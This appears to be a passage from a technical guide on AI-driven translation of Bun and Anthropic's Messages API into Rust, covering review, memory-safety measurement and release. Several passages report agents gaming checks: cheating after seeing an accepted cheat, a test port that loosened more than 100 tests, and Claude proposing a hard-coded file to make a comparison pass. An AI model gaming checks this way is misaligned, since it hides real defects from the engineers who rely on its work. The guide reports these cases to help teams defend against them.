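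- **Start new tasks in a new context.** Agents that had read an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.

Vaid also recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected code from the shared repository seems sensible too, although Vaid leaves that for later research.

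### Planting bugs to measure the reviewers

Published detection rates come from other people's code and often from older models, but a team can measure its own reviewers by planting mistakes, much as mutation testing measures tests. It could copy 200 translated functions that people and tests have already checked thoroughly, and plant one mistake in each of 100 of the copies. The reviewers then examine all 200 copies without knowing which ones contain mistakes.

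The 100 altered functions give each reviewer's detection rate, and the other 100 give a rough false-alarm rate. If a reviewer finds 70 of the planted bugs, its true detection rate for bugs of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%.

The same trial shows whether a second reviewer is worth paying for. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 of the 100 bugs. If about 9 of those bugs are the same, the reviewers' errors are close to independent, and the second reviewer catches about 21 bugs that the first missed. If 21 are the same, the second reviewer catches only 9 more, and the team could try a different model in its place.

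The planted bugs have to resemble real translation errors. Bun's regressions and mistakes the team has already found in its own port are good examples to imitate. If the reviewing model invents all the bugs, it may choose only those it can recognise. Even with well-chosen bugs, the trial can't test for kinds of error that nobody planted.

A team should repeat the trial whenever it changes models. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models, though better overall, missed bugs that older ones had caught.

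### Requiring a failing test for each complaint

A reviewer can also support a complaint with evidence. For a translation, the best evidence is usually an input on which the old and new programs behave differently:

1. The reviewer describes the error and writes a test that should expose it.
2. A script runs the test on both programs.
3. If the old program passes and the new one fails, the fixer repairs the translation.
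4. The script runs the test again, and the team keeps it in the test suite.

If a reviewer says that Bun crashes on text files with an odd number of bytes, you can test the claim in seconds with a three-byte file. A mistaken complaint usually fails at step 2, before the fixer can damage correct code. The method also makes it safe to collect complaints from many reviewers, including weak ones, because running the programs shows which complaints are right. It doesn't find bugs that no reviewer notices.

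Reviewers need to be able to run code to catch some problems, but they seldom run it unprompted. Yang and colleagues describe a case where running code exposed a problem that other models had missed. Claude Opus 5 installed the build tools for GitExtensions, a Windows program, and showed that the finished package lacked a required file.

Some real bugs are hard to demonstrate. Paina and colleagues told their judging models to write a program that triggered each reported bug, and a person graded 180 of the reports separately. In 49 cases the models, the person or both reached no conclusion. On the other 131, the models and the person agreed 93% of the time.

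The pipe bug could easily have been one of the inconclusive cases. A test that starts a program and closes its pipe might pass a thousand times, because the freed memory still holds the right data. AddressSanitizer or a similar memory checker would make the failure much easier to reproduce, but only if the test ran on the affected platform and reached the faulty line. So the team should neither discard a complaint that lacks a failing test nor send it straight to the fixer. If the complaint concerns unsafe code, memory shared with a C library or the timing of events, a person should read it.

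## Measuring how much memory safety was gained

Tests and reviews show how closely a translation matches the old program, but a team that rewrote its software for memory safety also needs to know how much safer the new program is. Using Rust isn't enough to establish this, because C2Rust's output is Rust that keeps the C program's raw pointers and can keep its buffer overflows.

Arvinte and Cornelius give the strictest standard, which is that code is memory-safe if it compiles and neither it nor any of its dependencies uses unsafe code. Hardly any large program meets this standard, because Rust's standard library contains unsafe blocks. Most teams therefore have to measure how much unsafe code they have and how well the rest of the program is protected from it.

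### Counting unsafe code

Sumner's July 2026 post says that about 4% of Bun's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, though its count of 27,000 lines out of 780,000 is closer to 3.5%. Seventy-eight percent of the blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library or the use of a pointer from C++. If each of the 13,000 or so `unsafe` keywords marks one block, the remaining 2,900 blocks average about six lines each.

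The count of unsafe code depends on what the search looks for. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI model wrote a week after the merge, found 13,365 unsafe blocks. A search quoted in FreeBSD Forums' *AI and Rust triggers* found 10,428, but it looked only for the word `unsafe` followed by an opening bracket, so it missed functions marked unsafe as a whole. Published counts should include the search command, as Bun's did.

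The reason each unsafe block exists also matters. The audit estimates that about 9,300 of Bun's blocks (70%) could become safe code, while about 4,000 would have to stay, many of them where Rust calls C or C++. It counts a block as removed only if safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour in a release build. Adding a debug assertion or hiding the block inside another function doesn't count. The 70% reduction is still only planned, and Sumner's count in July was about the same as the audit's in May.

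### Comparisons with hand-written Rust

Critics compared Bun with Rust programs that people had written. nlsmdn's *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub Stars* (2026) used Deno, another JavaScript runtime, and devtake used uv, a Python package manager. The table uses their figures for Deno and uv, and Sumner's for Bun.

| Program | Unsafe blocks | Lines of Rust | Blocks per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 13,000 | 780,000 | 17 |
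| Deno | 3,000 | 450,000 | 7 |
| uv | 73 | 350,000 | 0.2 |

devtake puts Bun's density at 181 times that of uv, but its own figures, which include a lower line count for Bun, give about 92 times. uv is a poor comparison anyway, because it doesn't contain a JavaScript engine written in C++. Deno does, but Bun points out that Deno keeps the Rust code that talks to its engine in a separate project and writes much of its runtime in TypeScript. Deno's count would be higher if it included that project.

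Bun has many unsafe blocks, but they are short, so the share of its lines that are unsafe code looks ordinary. That share is 3.5%, slightly below the 4% that Vander Stoep estimates for Android's Rust, most of which people wrote from scratch, though the two counts may not use the same method.

Bun's unsafe code is also widely scattered. According to nlsmdn, 56% of Bun's files contain unsafe code, compared with 27% of Deno's. A reviewer who wanted to concentrate on the files with unsafe code would still have to read more than half of Bun's files.

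The critics were looking at a day-old port. In *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, an engineer who was converting several large C and C++ programs replied to tuananh that the code always starts out this way, because the old program wasn't designed around Rust's rules.

Sumner replies to critics that the Zig code had no `unsafe` keyword to search for, so any of its 535,000 lines could have corrupted memory. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* also argues that the keyword is useful in general, because `unsafe` blocks show where a memory error probably started.

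That is a real gain, but Zig had some protection too. AkitaOnRails describes a Zig debugging allocator that detects leaks and memory freed twice. It works only on code the tests run, and it doesn't cover memory that C++ libraries allocate. The Rust compiler checks every path through safe code, whether or not a test reaches it.

Counts of unsafe Rust leave out the parts of a program written in other languages. About 20% of Bun's own code is C++, and Bun also embeds several C and C++ libraries. A memory error in any of this code can also corrupt the Rust code's data.

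### Soundness

A count doesn't show whether any of the blocks are wrong. Unsafe code is sound only if no safe code can use it to cause undefined behaviour, and Rust's documentation for Miri, a checking tool, extends this to combinations with other sound code. This function is unsound:

```rust
fn first(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *a.get_unchecked(0) }
}
```

`get_unchecked` skips the bounds check. The function works if the array holds at least one number, but if the array is empty, it reads memory that may belong to something else. The first line doesn't mark the function `unsafe`, so the compiler lets any safe code pass an empty array. The function would be unsound even if every current caller passed a non-empty array, because a caller added later might not.

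If a similar function wrote to the array instead of reading from it, it could overwrite a variable in a file that has no unsafe code. The program might then crash in that file, where a programmer would find no bug. The compiler's guarantees for safe code hold only if every safe function it calls is sound, so one unsound function can break them even if very little of the code is unsafe.

A programmer can repair `first` by checking for an empty array, or can instead declare the whole function unsafe and document that the array must not be empty. Each caller then needs its own unsafe block, which makes the caller's responsibility visible but doesn't prevent a call with an empty array.

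Bun's audit says that some of the port's safe functions were wrong in this way. It lists repairing them as the first of eight steps, although this would not lower the count.

### The PathString fault

On 15 May, the day after the merge, a Rust developer called AwesomeQubic reported one of these functions in issue 30719 in Bun's repository. The function, `PathString::init`, makes a path from a piece of text. wiggels-dev.pages.dev (2026) gives a simplified version, which works roughly like this:

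```rust
struct PathString { bytes: &'static [u8] }

fn init(text: &[u8]) -> PathString {
    PathString { bytes: unsafe { transmute(text) } }
}

let name = vec![b'a', b'b', b'c'];
let path = init(&name);
drop(name);                    // frees the text
println!("{:?}", path.bytes);  // reads the freed memory
```

The last four lines are safe Rust, and they compile. A type that borrows text normally has a lifetime, and the compiler would then reject `drop(name)` because `path` still borrows the text. `'static` is the lifetime of data that exists until the program ends, and `transmute` makes the compiler treat a value as another type without checking it. Together they make the compiler treat the text as if it were never freed.

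The error message ndiddy quotes in *Rust codebase fails Miri checks with dangling reference UB* shows that Bun's real code rebuilds the text from a stored address instead of using `transmute`. The effect is the same. nlsmdn traces both this fault and a second one reported the same day to the agents copying patterns that are acceptable in Zig but break Rust's rules.

According to the issue's title, the code allowed undefined behaviour in safe Rust. One commenter on Hacker News objected that the undefined behaviour was in an unsafe block, where people expect it. Another replied, correctly by the definition of soundness, that the fault was in `PathString` because safe code could trigger the undefined behaviour.

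According to wiggels-dev.pages.dev, Bun's team merged a fix that declares `init` unsafe and documents that the text must outlive the path. A summary dated 16 May, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), still describes the fix as proposed. Adding a lifetime would have been better, since the compiler could then check every use, but about 70 places in the code call `init`. Each call now needs the `unsafe` keyword, so the fix raises Bun's unsafe count even though it makes the interface more accurate.

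Two weeks after the merge, Bun's team made the more thorough kind of repair to `StringJoiner`, which joins pieces of text. Sumner (2026), in *strings*, explains that the old version stored the address of each piece without a lifetime, so every caller had to know to keep the text alive long enough. The new version has a lifetime, so the compiler checks this for most callers. The change also fixed a use-after-free in the bundler, which had stored the address of temporary text and could read the text after it was freed.

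According to Sumner, this change removed six uses of `unsafe` and added 11. Four of the removed uses had turned off a compiler check for every present and future use of the type. Each added use applies to only one place, and nearly all have a written explanation of why it is safe there. Because the total rose by five, a team that judged the change only by the count would have rejected it.

### What Miri can find

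Miri runs a Rust program one step at a time and tracks which memory each pointer is allowed to use. When it runs the `PathString` example, it stops with an error about a dangling reference (one to freed memory). An ordinary run might print garbage, or the right text if nothing has reused the memory yet.

Miri found this fault by running a program that AwesomeQubic wrote to misuse the function, not by running Bun's tests. A commenter on Hacker News points out that Miri catches such a fault only if somebody writes a program like this. The report therefore proved that `init` was unsound, but not that Bun itself ever freed the text too early. wiggels-dev.pages.dev credits Rust's tools with catching the bugs before anyone ran the code, which can't be right, since Miri only checks code by running it.

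If Miri reports undefined behaviour, the code is definitely wrong, but code that passes could still have undefined behaviour with another input or a different order of events. Miri also imitates only a small part of the operating system and, according to Rust's documentation, doesn't support networking. That is a serious limit for Bun, which people use to run web servers.

Bun's team added a command for running Miri within days of the report. According to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), the command covers selected crates written purely in Rust, and the same change fixed a serious fault in the `HiveArray` container. By July, Miri was checking a growing part of the code in Bun's automated tests. Miri is little help with the thousands of one-line blocks that call C or C++, so the team needs AddressSanitizer for those.

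The `HiveArray` fault involved aliasing, which means having more than one pointer to the same data. Rust's compiler assumes that nothing else will use the data behind a `&mut` reference while that reference is in use. Zig's compiler doesn't assume this for ordinary pointers. Suppose a Bun function holds a `&mut` reference to a network connection and calls some JavaScript, which closes the connection through another pointer. Rust's compiler may assume that the connection hasn't changed and omit a check for whether it is still open.

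According to *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), agents searched for such cases before the merge. They began with 277 suspicious places and read the machine code for the 73 that survived a first review. The compiler had produced wrong code in 23 of these. Another 46 broke the same rule but happened to compile correctly, so a new compiler version could turn them into bugs. Bun's team removed the cause of most of them by changing how it generates the functions that JavaScript calls, but michaellady found one of the 23 still unfixed two days after the merge. A line-by-line port can therefore add memory errors that the old program didn't have, and counting uses of `unsafe` does little to reveal them.

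Some older errors also remained after the rewrite. A later pull request on GitHub describes one. When a script supplied a file path in a resizable buffer, Bun kept using that buffer while it worked on the file in the background, and the script could shrink the buffer before Bun finished. The fix copies the path first. Any user's script could have triggered the error, although it isn't known to have caused a crash.

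### What remains after memory errors are gone

Intel's translation of libgit2 had no unsafe blocks, but `git blame` crashed because the program compared two addresses instead of the contents stored there. Comparing addresses and comparing contents are both memory-safe, so no measure in this section would distinguish between them.

Bun had faults of this kind as well. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists changes from the week of the merge. Bun stopped automatically resending certain web requests after a lost connection. If such a request made a payment, the customer could have paid twice. Another change stopped Bun from turning text into numbers when it saved and reloaded a YAML file. It is unclear from the changelog whether the port introduced these faults, but both can occur in safe Rust.

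In the same week, the team patched 36 security issues that an attacker could reach. michaellady reports that the team also withdrew three automatic fixes that were wrong. One introduced a use-after-free in code meant to stop a leak. Another was meant to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its own folder, but the check it added did nothing.

For comparison, Ubuntu has replaced many of the basic Unix commands, such as those that copy, move and delete files, with Rust versions written mostly by people. A security audit of these versions reportedly found no memory errors but still led to security advisories.

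Commands like these often run with an administrator's rights on files that other users can change, which allows attacks that don't depend on memory errors. Suppose a command checks that `/tmp/report` is an ordinary file and then opens it by name for writing. Between those two steps, another user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the command overwrites that instead. Safe Rust allows this code because the borrow checker checks references in memory, not files on disk. Someone has to notice the gap and make the command open the file first, then check the file it opened.

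### A checklist for accepting a safety claim

A team should ask for all of these measurements before accepting that a rewrite has made a program safer. The first two take minutes to collect, but the last takes years.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Count unsafe blocks and lines, along with any remaining C and C++ | How much code the compiler can't check | Whether any of that code is wrong |
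| Forbid unsafe code in every crate that doesn't need it | That the crate's own code is safe if everything it calls is sound | Errors in its dependencies |
| For every safe function with an unsafe block inside, look for a safe call that breaks it | Unsound functions such as `PathString::init` | That none remain, because reviewers miss some |
| Run Miri on the crates written purely in Rust | Undefined behaviour in the runs it checks, including broken aliasing rules | Errors on other inputs, in C code or in most system calls |
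| Run the whole program with AddressSanitizer, using tests and a fuzzer | Many memory errors, including some at the boundary with C | Errors on paths that no input reaches, and most aliasing errors |
| Have someone review permissions, file handling and network requests | Security flaws that safe Rust allows | Anything about memory safety |
| Record the memory errors found after release, per million lines | Whether users are safer than they were with the old program | Errors that nobody has found yet |

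## Releasing and maintaining the rewritten program

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) argues that checking a rewrite of a live system can be harder than writing it, because users often rely on quirks that no test covers. To find those quirks, a team has to run the new program on real requests, at first without using its answers.

### Anthropic's Messages API

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps reach Claude through the Messages API. Anthropic wrote the API in Python in 2023, when it did little more than forward requests. By late 2025 it also checked each request, converted it into a form the model can read, split it into tokens and ran safety classifiers on it. Python added overhead at every step, and traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026.

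Anthropic's engineers first rewrote only a slow part of the Claude API in Rust, the code that interprets the model's output, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026). This cut processor use by 8–10%, but every token of a reply then crossed between Python and Rust three times, and the engineers decided that the saving didn't justify the complexity.

Claude wrote a first version of the main request path in Rust in about a week. In April 2026 the Rust version passed about 98% of the tests, but on live traffic only about a quarter of its inputs to the model matched the Python version's.

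The roughly 700 tests depended on the Python code, so someone had to port them too. A later check found more than 100 places where the port had loosened a test. The tests also couldn't cover every combination of settings. Twenty on/off features have over a million combinations, and testing them all on one model would take 12 days at one second each. A test suite also gives rare and common features equal weight, but a single difference in a step that most requests go through makes most requests differ.

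One difference involved emoji, which the Python version wrote as character codes and the Rust version wrote directly. Python's standard JSON library, for example, turns a grinning face into the 12 characters `\ud83d\ude00`. Claude accepts almost any text, so neither version reports an error, but the answer may change. Many such differences probably did little harm, so the 25% match doesn't mean that three-quarters of customers would have received worse answers.

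### Comparing the versions on live requests

Running a new program on copies of live requests, without using its answers, is called shadowing. Anthropic's version worked roughly like this:

1. The Python code prepares the model's input from a customer's request. The Rust code prepares its own input from a copy of the request.
2. The system compares the two inputs.
3. The model runs once, on the Python version's input.
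4. Both versions process the model's output, and the system compares the results.
5. The customer gets the Python version's answer.

Running the model twice would have counted each request twice towards customers' bills and usage limits. It would also have ruined the comparison, because Claude can answer the same request differently each time.

Anthropic says it didn't read customers' requests or Claude's replies for this. The system recorded only the stage at which a difference appeared, its position in the text and its length. The same mistake tends to produce similar records, so a program could sort thousands of differences into far fewer groups. Two mistakes with similar records could still end up in one group, and the second would show up only after someone had fixed the first.

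Every 10 to 30 minutes, the program grouped the latest differences and reported any new kind to a coordinating agent. That agent assigned another agent to investigate and opened a Slack thread where engineers could follow the work. The investigating agent couldn't see the customer's request, so it guessed the cause and wrote its own request that produced the same difference. It then changed the Rust code until the two versions matched. Comparing inputs took less than a second because it didn't involve the model.

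An engineer reviewed each fix before it went back into the live comparison, where the trace should disappear. In mid-May, one large remaining difference arose because the Rust version's instructions to the model lacked the description of the web search tool. Claude proposed copying the text into a file, and the comparison passed. An engineer rejected the fix because the finished program would have to get the description from the internal service that supplies it, so the team would soon have discarded the file. The copy would also have been out of date if someone later changed the description in that service. Matching output can't reveal this kind of problem.

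Anthropic kept the reasons for such rejections where later agents could read them. In June, Claude turned about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited. One rule required agents to copy Python's behaviour exactly instead of guessing at it. Claude then found seven more places in the existing Rust code that relied on guesses.

Anthropic moved general traffic to the Rust version of its API in September, at least four months after the code had passed 98% of its tests. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the code took a week to write but months to prepare for release. The API stayed up throughout, and its developers kept adding features. Processor use per request fell by about 70%, and the median wait for the first part of a reply fell by about 20%, measured on requests from Claude Code customers.

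Live traffic is also a better sample of real use than fuzzed inputs, so the 3/*n* bound from the section on tests fits it better. But the bound covers only current use, not a feature that customers start using next month or a job that runs only at the end of the year.

Shadowing is harder when a program acts on the outside world. If both versions of a payment program send the payment, the customer pays twice, so the team has to replace the new version's connection to the bank with a stand-in that records payments without sending them. Shadowing then doesn't test the real connection, so errors in it can appear only after release.

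### Releasing to a few users first

The next step is a canary release, in which a small share of users get the new program's responses. It can expose slow responses, memory that runs out under load, and errors in the connections that had to be replaced for shadowing.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and 0.1% of them fail for ordinary reasons in either version. A translation error makes the new version also fail on one request in 10,000. The last column shows how much the ordinary failures typically vary by chance.

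| Share of requests on the new version | Ordinary failures a day | Extra failures a day | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | ±10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | ±32 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | ±71 |

When the new version handles 1% of requests, a day's extra failures look like chance. The team could wait ten days or raise the share to 10% for one day. Either way, about 100 requests fail before the team can distinguish the error from chance, so starting with a small share does little to protect users from a rare error. But it does limit the harm from a severe one, because if the new version fails on every request, the team can see this within seconds at 1%, and 99% of users never notice.

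Failures also rise and fall with the time of day, so the team should compare the new version with the old one over the same hours.

Counting failures wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's emoji difference, because the affected requests succeeded. A team therefore needs to compare the old and new programs' results before it relies on monitoring. After release, it can also watch for changes in answer length, the number of panics, memory use and complaints.

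### A tested way back

LiteLLM, which gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models, lets users choose separately for each model whether to use its Rust code. A Python program still receives every request and checks who sent it. The Rust code translates the request and sends it on, and if anything goes wrong, Python handles the request instead. Each response from the Rust code carries a label, so an engineer investigating a complaint can see which version handled the request.

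Automatically retrying in Python when the Rust code fails protects users from crashes and reported errors, but a wrong answer that looks normal still reaches them. The retry can also repeat work. If the Rust code failed after the model had answered, the Python code might request a second answer at extra cost.

In LiteLLM's benchmarks, the Rust version handles 15 times as many requests per second and cuts the delay it adds to each request from 7.5 milliseconds to 0.05. That should save on servers, but someone waiting several seconds for a model's reply won't notice the shorter delay.

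Switching back to the old program gets harder once the new one has saved data. If a company's Rust image decoder stores its results in a new format, the old C decoder may not be able to read them. The team could first release a C version that reads both formats, then let the Rust version write the new one. It should also practise switching back by sending some traffic to the old program for an hour and checking that everything still works.

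Returning to the old program also brings back its memory errors. Google removed the sandbox around image decoding after it replaced giflib. A team that does this has to restore the sandbox before it can safely return to the C version, so it would be simpler to keep the sandbox until nobody expects to go back.

### Bun after the merge

Bun runs on other people's computers, so its team couldn't compare the two versions on all of its users' work. The team relied instead on volunteers, one large internal user and automated searches for bugs.

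After the merge on 14 May, anyone could install the Rust version of Bun as a test release with `bun upgrade --canary`. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, in version 2.1.181. As Willison noted, the Rust version still hadn't appeared in a tagged Bun release outside canary, so Claude Code's users were testing it without having chosen to.

According to Sumner's July post, Bun's team also found that the median startup time on Linux in real use fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds after the switch.

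By July, a Claude-based security tool had reviewed the code 11 times, and the team had dealt with its findings. Sumner doesn't give the number of findings in each round, so it's unclear how much another round with the same tool would find. It would probably find little if the count had fallen from 50 in the first round to one in the last, but probably more if every round had found about five.

The parser fuzzers described earlier cover about 14 kinds of input, from JavaScript and CSS to version numbers. They led to only about 15 fixes in 100 billion runs, which suggests that the parsers rarely crash, but fuzzers of this kind mostly detect crashes and hangs. If the Rust version misread a colour in a CSS file and carried on, the fuzzer would detect the error only if it compared the result with the last Zig version's.

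The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Bun 1.4.2, released in September, fixed the installation panic and the late "online" event described earlier.

Prisma gave one of the more useful reports from users. Besides the memory leak mentioned earlier, its database connections hadn't recovered after a virtual machine paused and resumed. Its engineers tested the Rust version on both failures, and it handled them. This is good evidence that the rewrite solved Prisma's old problems, but tests for known failures can easily miss new ones.

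### Translation errors and other changes

Anyone who moved from Bun 1.3.14, the last Zig version, to 1.4 got the translation and three months of other changes at once. If their program then broke, they could try it on three versions:

| Last Zig version | Rust version just after the merge | Stable Rust version | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Fails | The translation |
| Works | Fails | Works | A translation error that the team has fixed |
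| Works | Works | Fails | A later change |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | An old bug, or a mistake in the user's program |

This shows when the behaviour changed, but not whether anyone intended the change. For instance, Bun now accepts the deeply nested file that the Zig version rejected, though nobody planned this. Most people would call it an improvement, but a program that relied on the error to reject such files would now accept them.

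The improvements also have more than one cause. The Linux version of Bun shrank from 88 MB to 70 MB, but the initial rewrite accounts for only 6.8 MB of that. On Windows, it accounts for 3.8 MB of an 18 MB reduction. The rest came from later work, such as removing unused language data, and the team could presumably have done some of that work in Zig.

A team that wants to know what its translation broke should release a faithful port with as few other changes as possible. Anthropic's rule about copying Python exactly helped in the same way, because engineers could treat almost any difference as a mistake.

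### What the critics' numbers leave out

Critics of Bun's rewrite point to the delay before the stable release, thousands of open pull requests, and a mostly automated commit history.

The 14-week delay, about nine times as long as the translation itself, shows that passing the tests didn't make Bun ready for release. But the team could have shortened the delay by releasing sooner with more bugs, so its length isn't evidence of poor code. The whole process took less than four months, compared with the year that Sumner estimated for three engineers.

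Thousands of open pull requests are a problem for a volunteer whose bug fix is waiting among them. The backlog isn't evidence that the Rust code is worse than the Zig code, because agents can open pull requests much faster than people can review them in any language. To blame the rewrite, critics would need to compare the backlog before and after the merge and count how many of the requests fix real bugs.

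The share of automated commits shows who wrote the changes, but not how many are wrong or whether a person reviewed them. It would be more useful to know how many regressions each release causes, how long the team takes to fix them, and whether people outside the company still contribute.

### Keeping the program working

Until the old program is gone, the team must keep two versions consistent. Anthropic added a check that made anyone who changed the Python code deal with the Rust code as well. This gives the work to the person who understands the change, but it slows down every developer on the old version. GitHub limited this extra work in its port of the Copilot runtime by replacing one part at a time.

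Maintaining both versions for a long time can use up the savings from a cheap translation. In the earlier worked decision, $700,000 was budgeted over five years for copying changes into a library that cost $15,000 to translate. A team should therefore set a date for retiring the old version, late enough for rare but important jobs to have run, such as a payroll program's year-end processing.

People who know only the old language also have to learn the new one. Sumner argues that anyone who understands Bun's Zig code will understand the Rust, and shows a function whose Zig and Rust versions match almost line for line. One difference is that the Zig version receives a whole `Scope` object, while the Rust version receives only the scope's kind. A Zig programmer could follow both, but to change the Rust safely they would also need to know things like the borrow checker's rules and that release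 builds leave out `debug_assert!`.

Sumner plans to make the code more like ordinary Rust over time. This should help new Rust programmers, but it will make developers' knowledge of the Zig code less useful. It will also make the Rust and Zig versions harder to compare when someone suspects a translation error.

Other people's software may depend on the old program's interface. InfoQ reports that Google kept its Rust replacement for giflib compatible with the original C library. Users therefore don't have to change their programs, but the Rust code has to keep accepting raw pointers from C. If the team also offers a safer Rust interface, new programs can use it, but someone has to maintain both interfaces.

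The maintainers also have to repair code that none of them wrote. Bun's team has Claude draft the fixes for people to review. This works when a parser crashes on a short file, but it may work less well when a service is failing and the engineer on duty has never read the code.

Before release, a team can test whether its maintainers are able to fix errors in the rewritten program. Someone plants a realistic error in a test copy, and an engineer who didn't run the translation has to find it, fix it and release the correction. If this takes two days, the team needs better documentation, better logs or a longer period in which it can return to the old program. Running the exercise once without an AI model would show how well engineers can do this work when the model is unavailable.

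### Rewrites that the maintainers don't adopt

Bun's developers replaced their own program, so users got the Rust version when they upgraded. Someone outside an open-source project who translates its library can't switch users to the new version this way. Most people get a library like curl from their operating system or inside another product, and they keep getting the C version until the people who package it decide to switch.

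Those people have good reasons to wait. They need someone to answer security reports, support unusual processors and keep the interface stable for years, and an $8,600 translation doesn't include any of that. The original program's maintainers may not want to do this work, because they would have to give up code they know well and learn a language they didn't choose.

An abandoned translation can become more dangerous than the original. If someone had made a perfectly faithful copy of curl in safe Rust at the start of 2026 and never updated it, the copy could have contained up to 67 of the year's 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, the ones that Rust probably wouldn't have prevented. Curl's developers fixed these and published descriptions of them, so an attacker could try each one on the copy.

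Anyone planning such a rewrite should therefore talk to the maintainers before translating anything. The Great Refactor includes money for maintainers, which would help, but some may refuse any complete rewrite. Those maintainers might still accept one parser in Rust behind the existing C interface. Every user who installs the next update of the official library would then get the parser, whereas a complete rewrite that nobody packages protects only the few who find and install it themselves.
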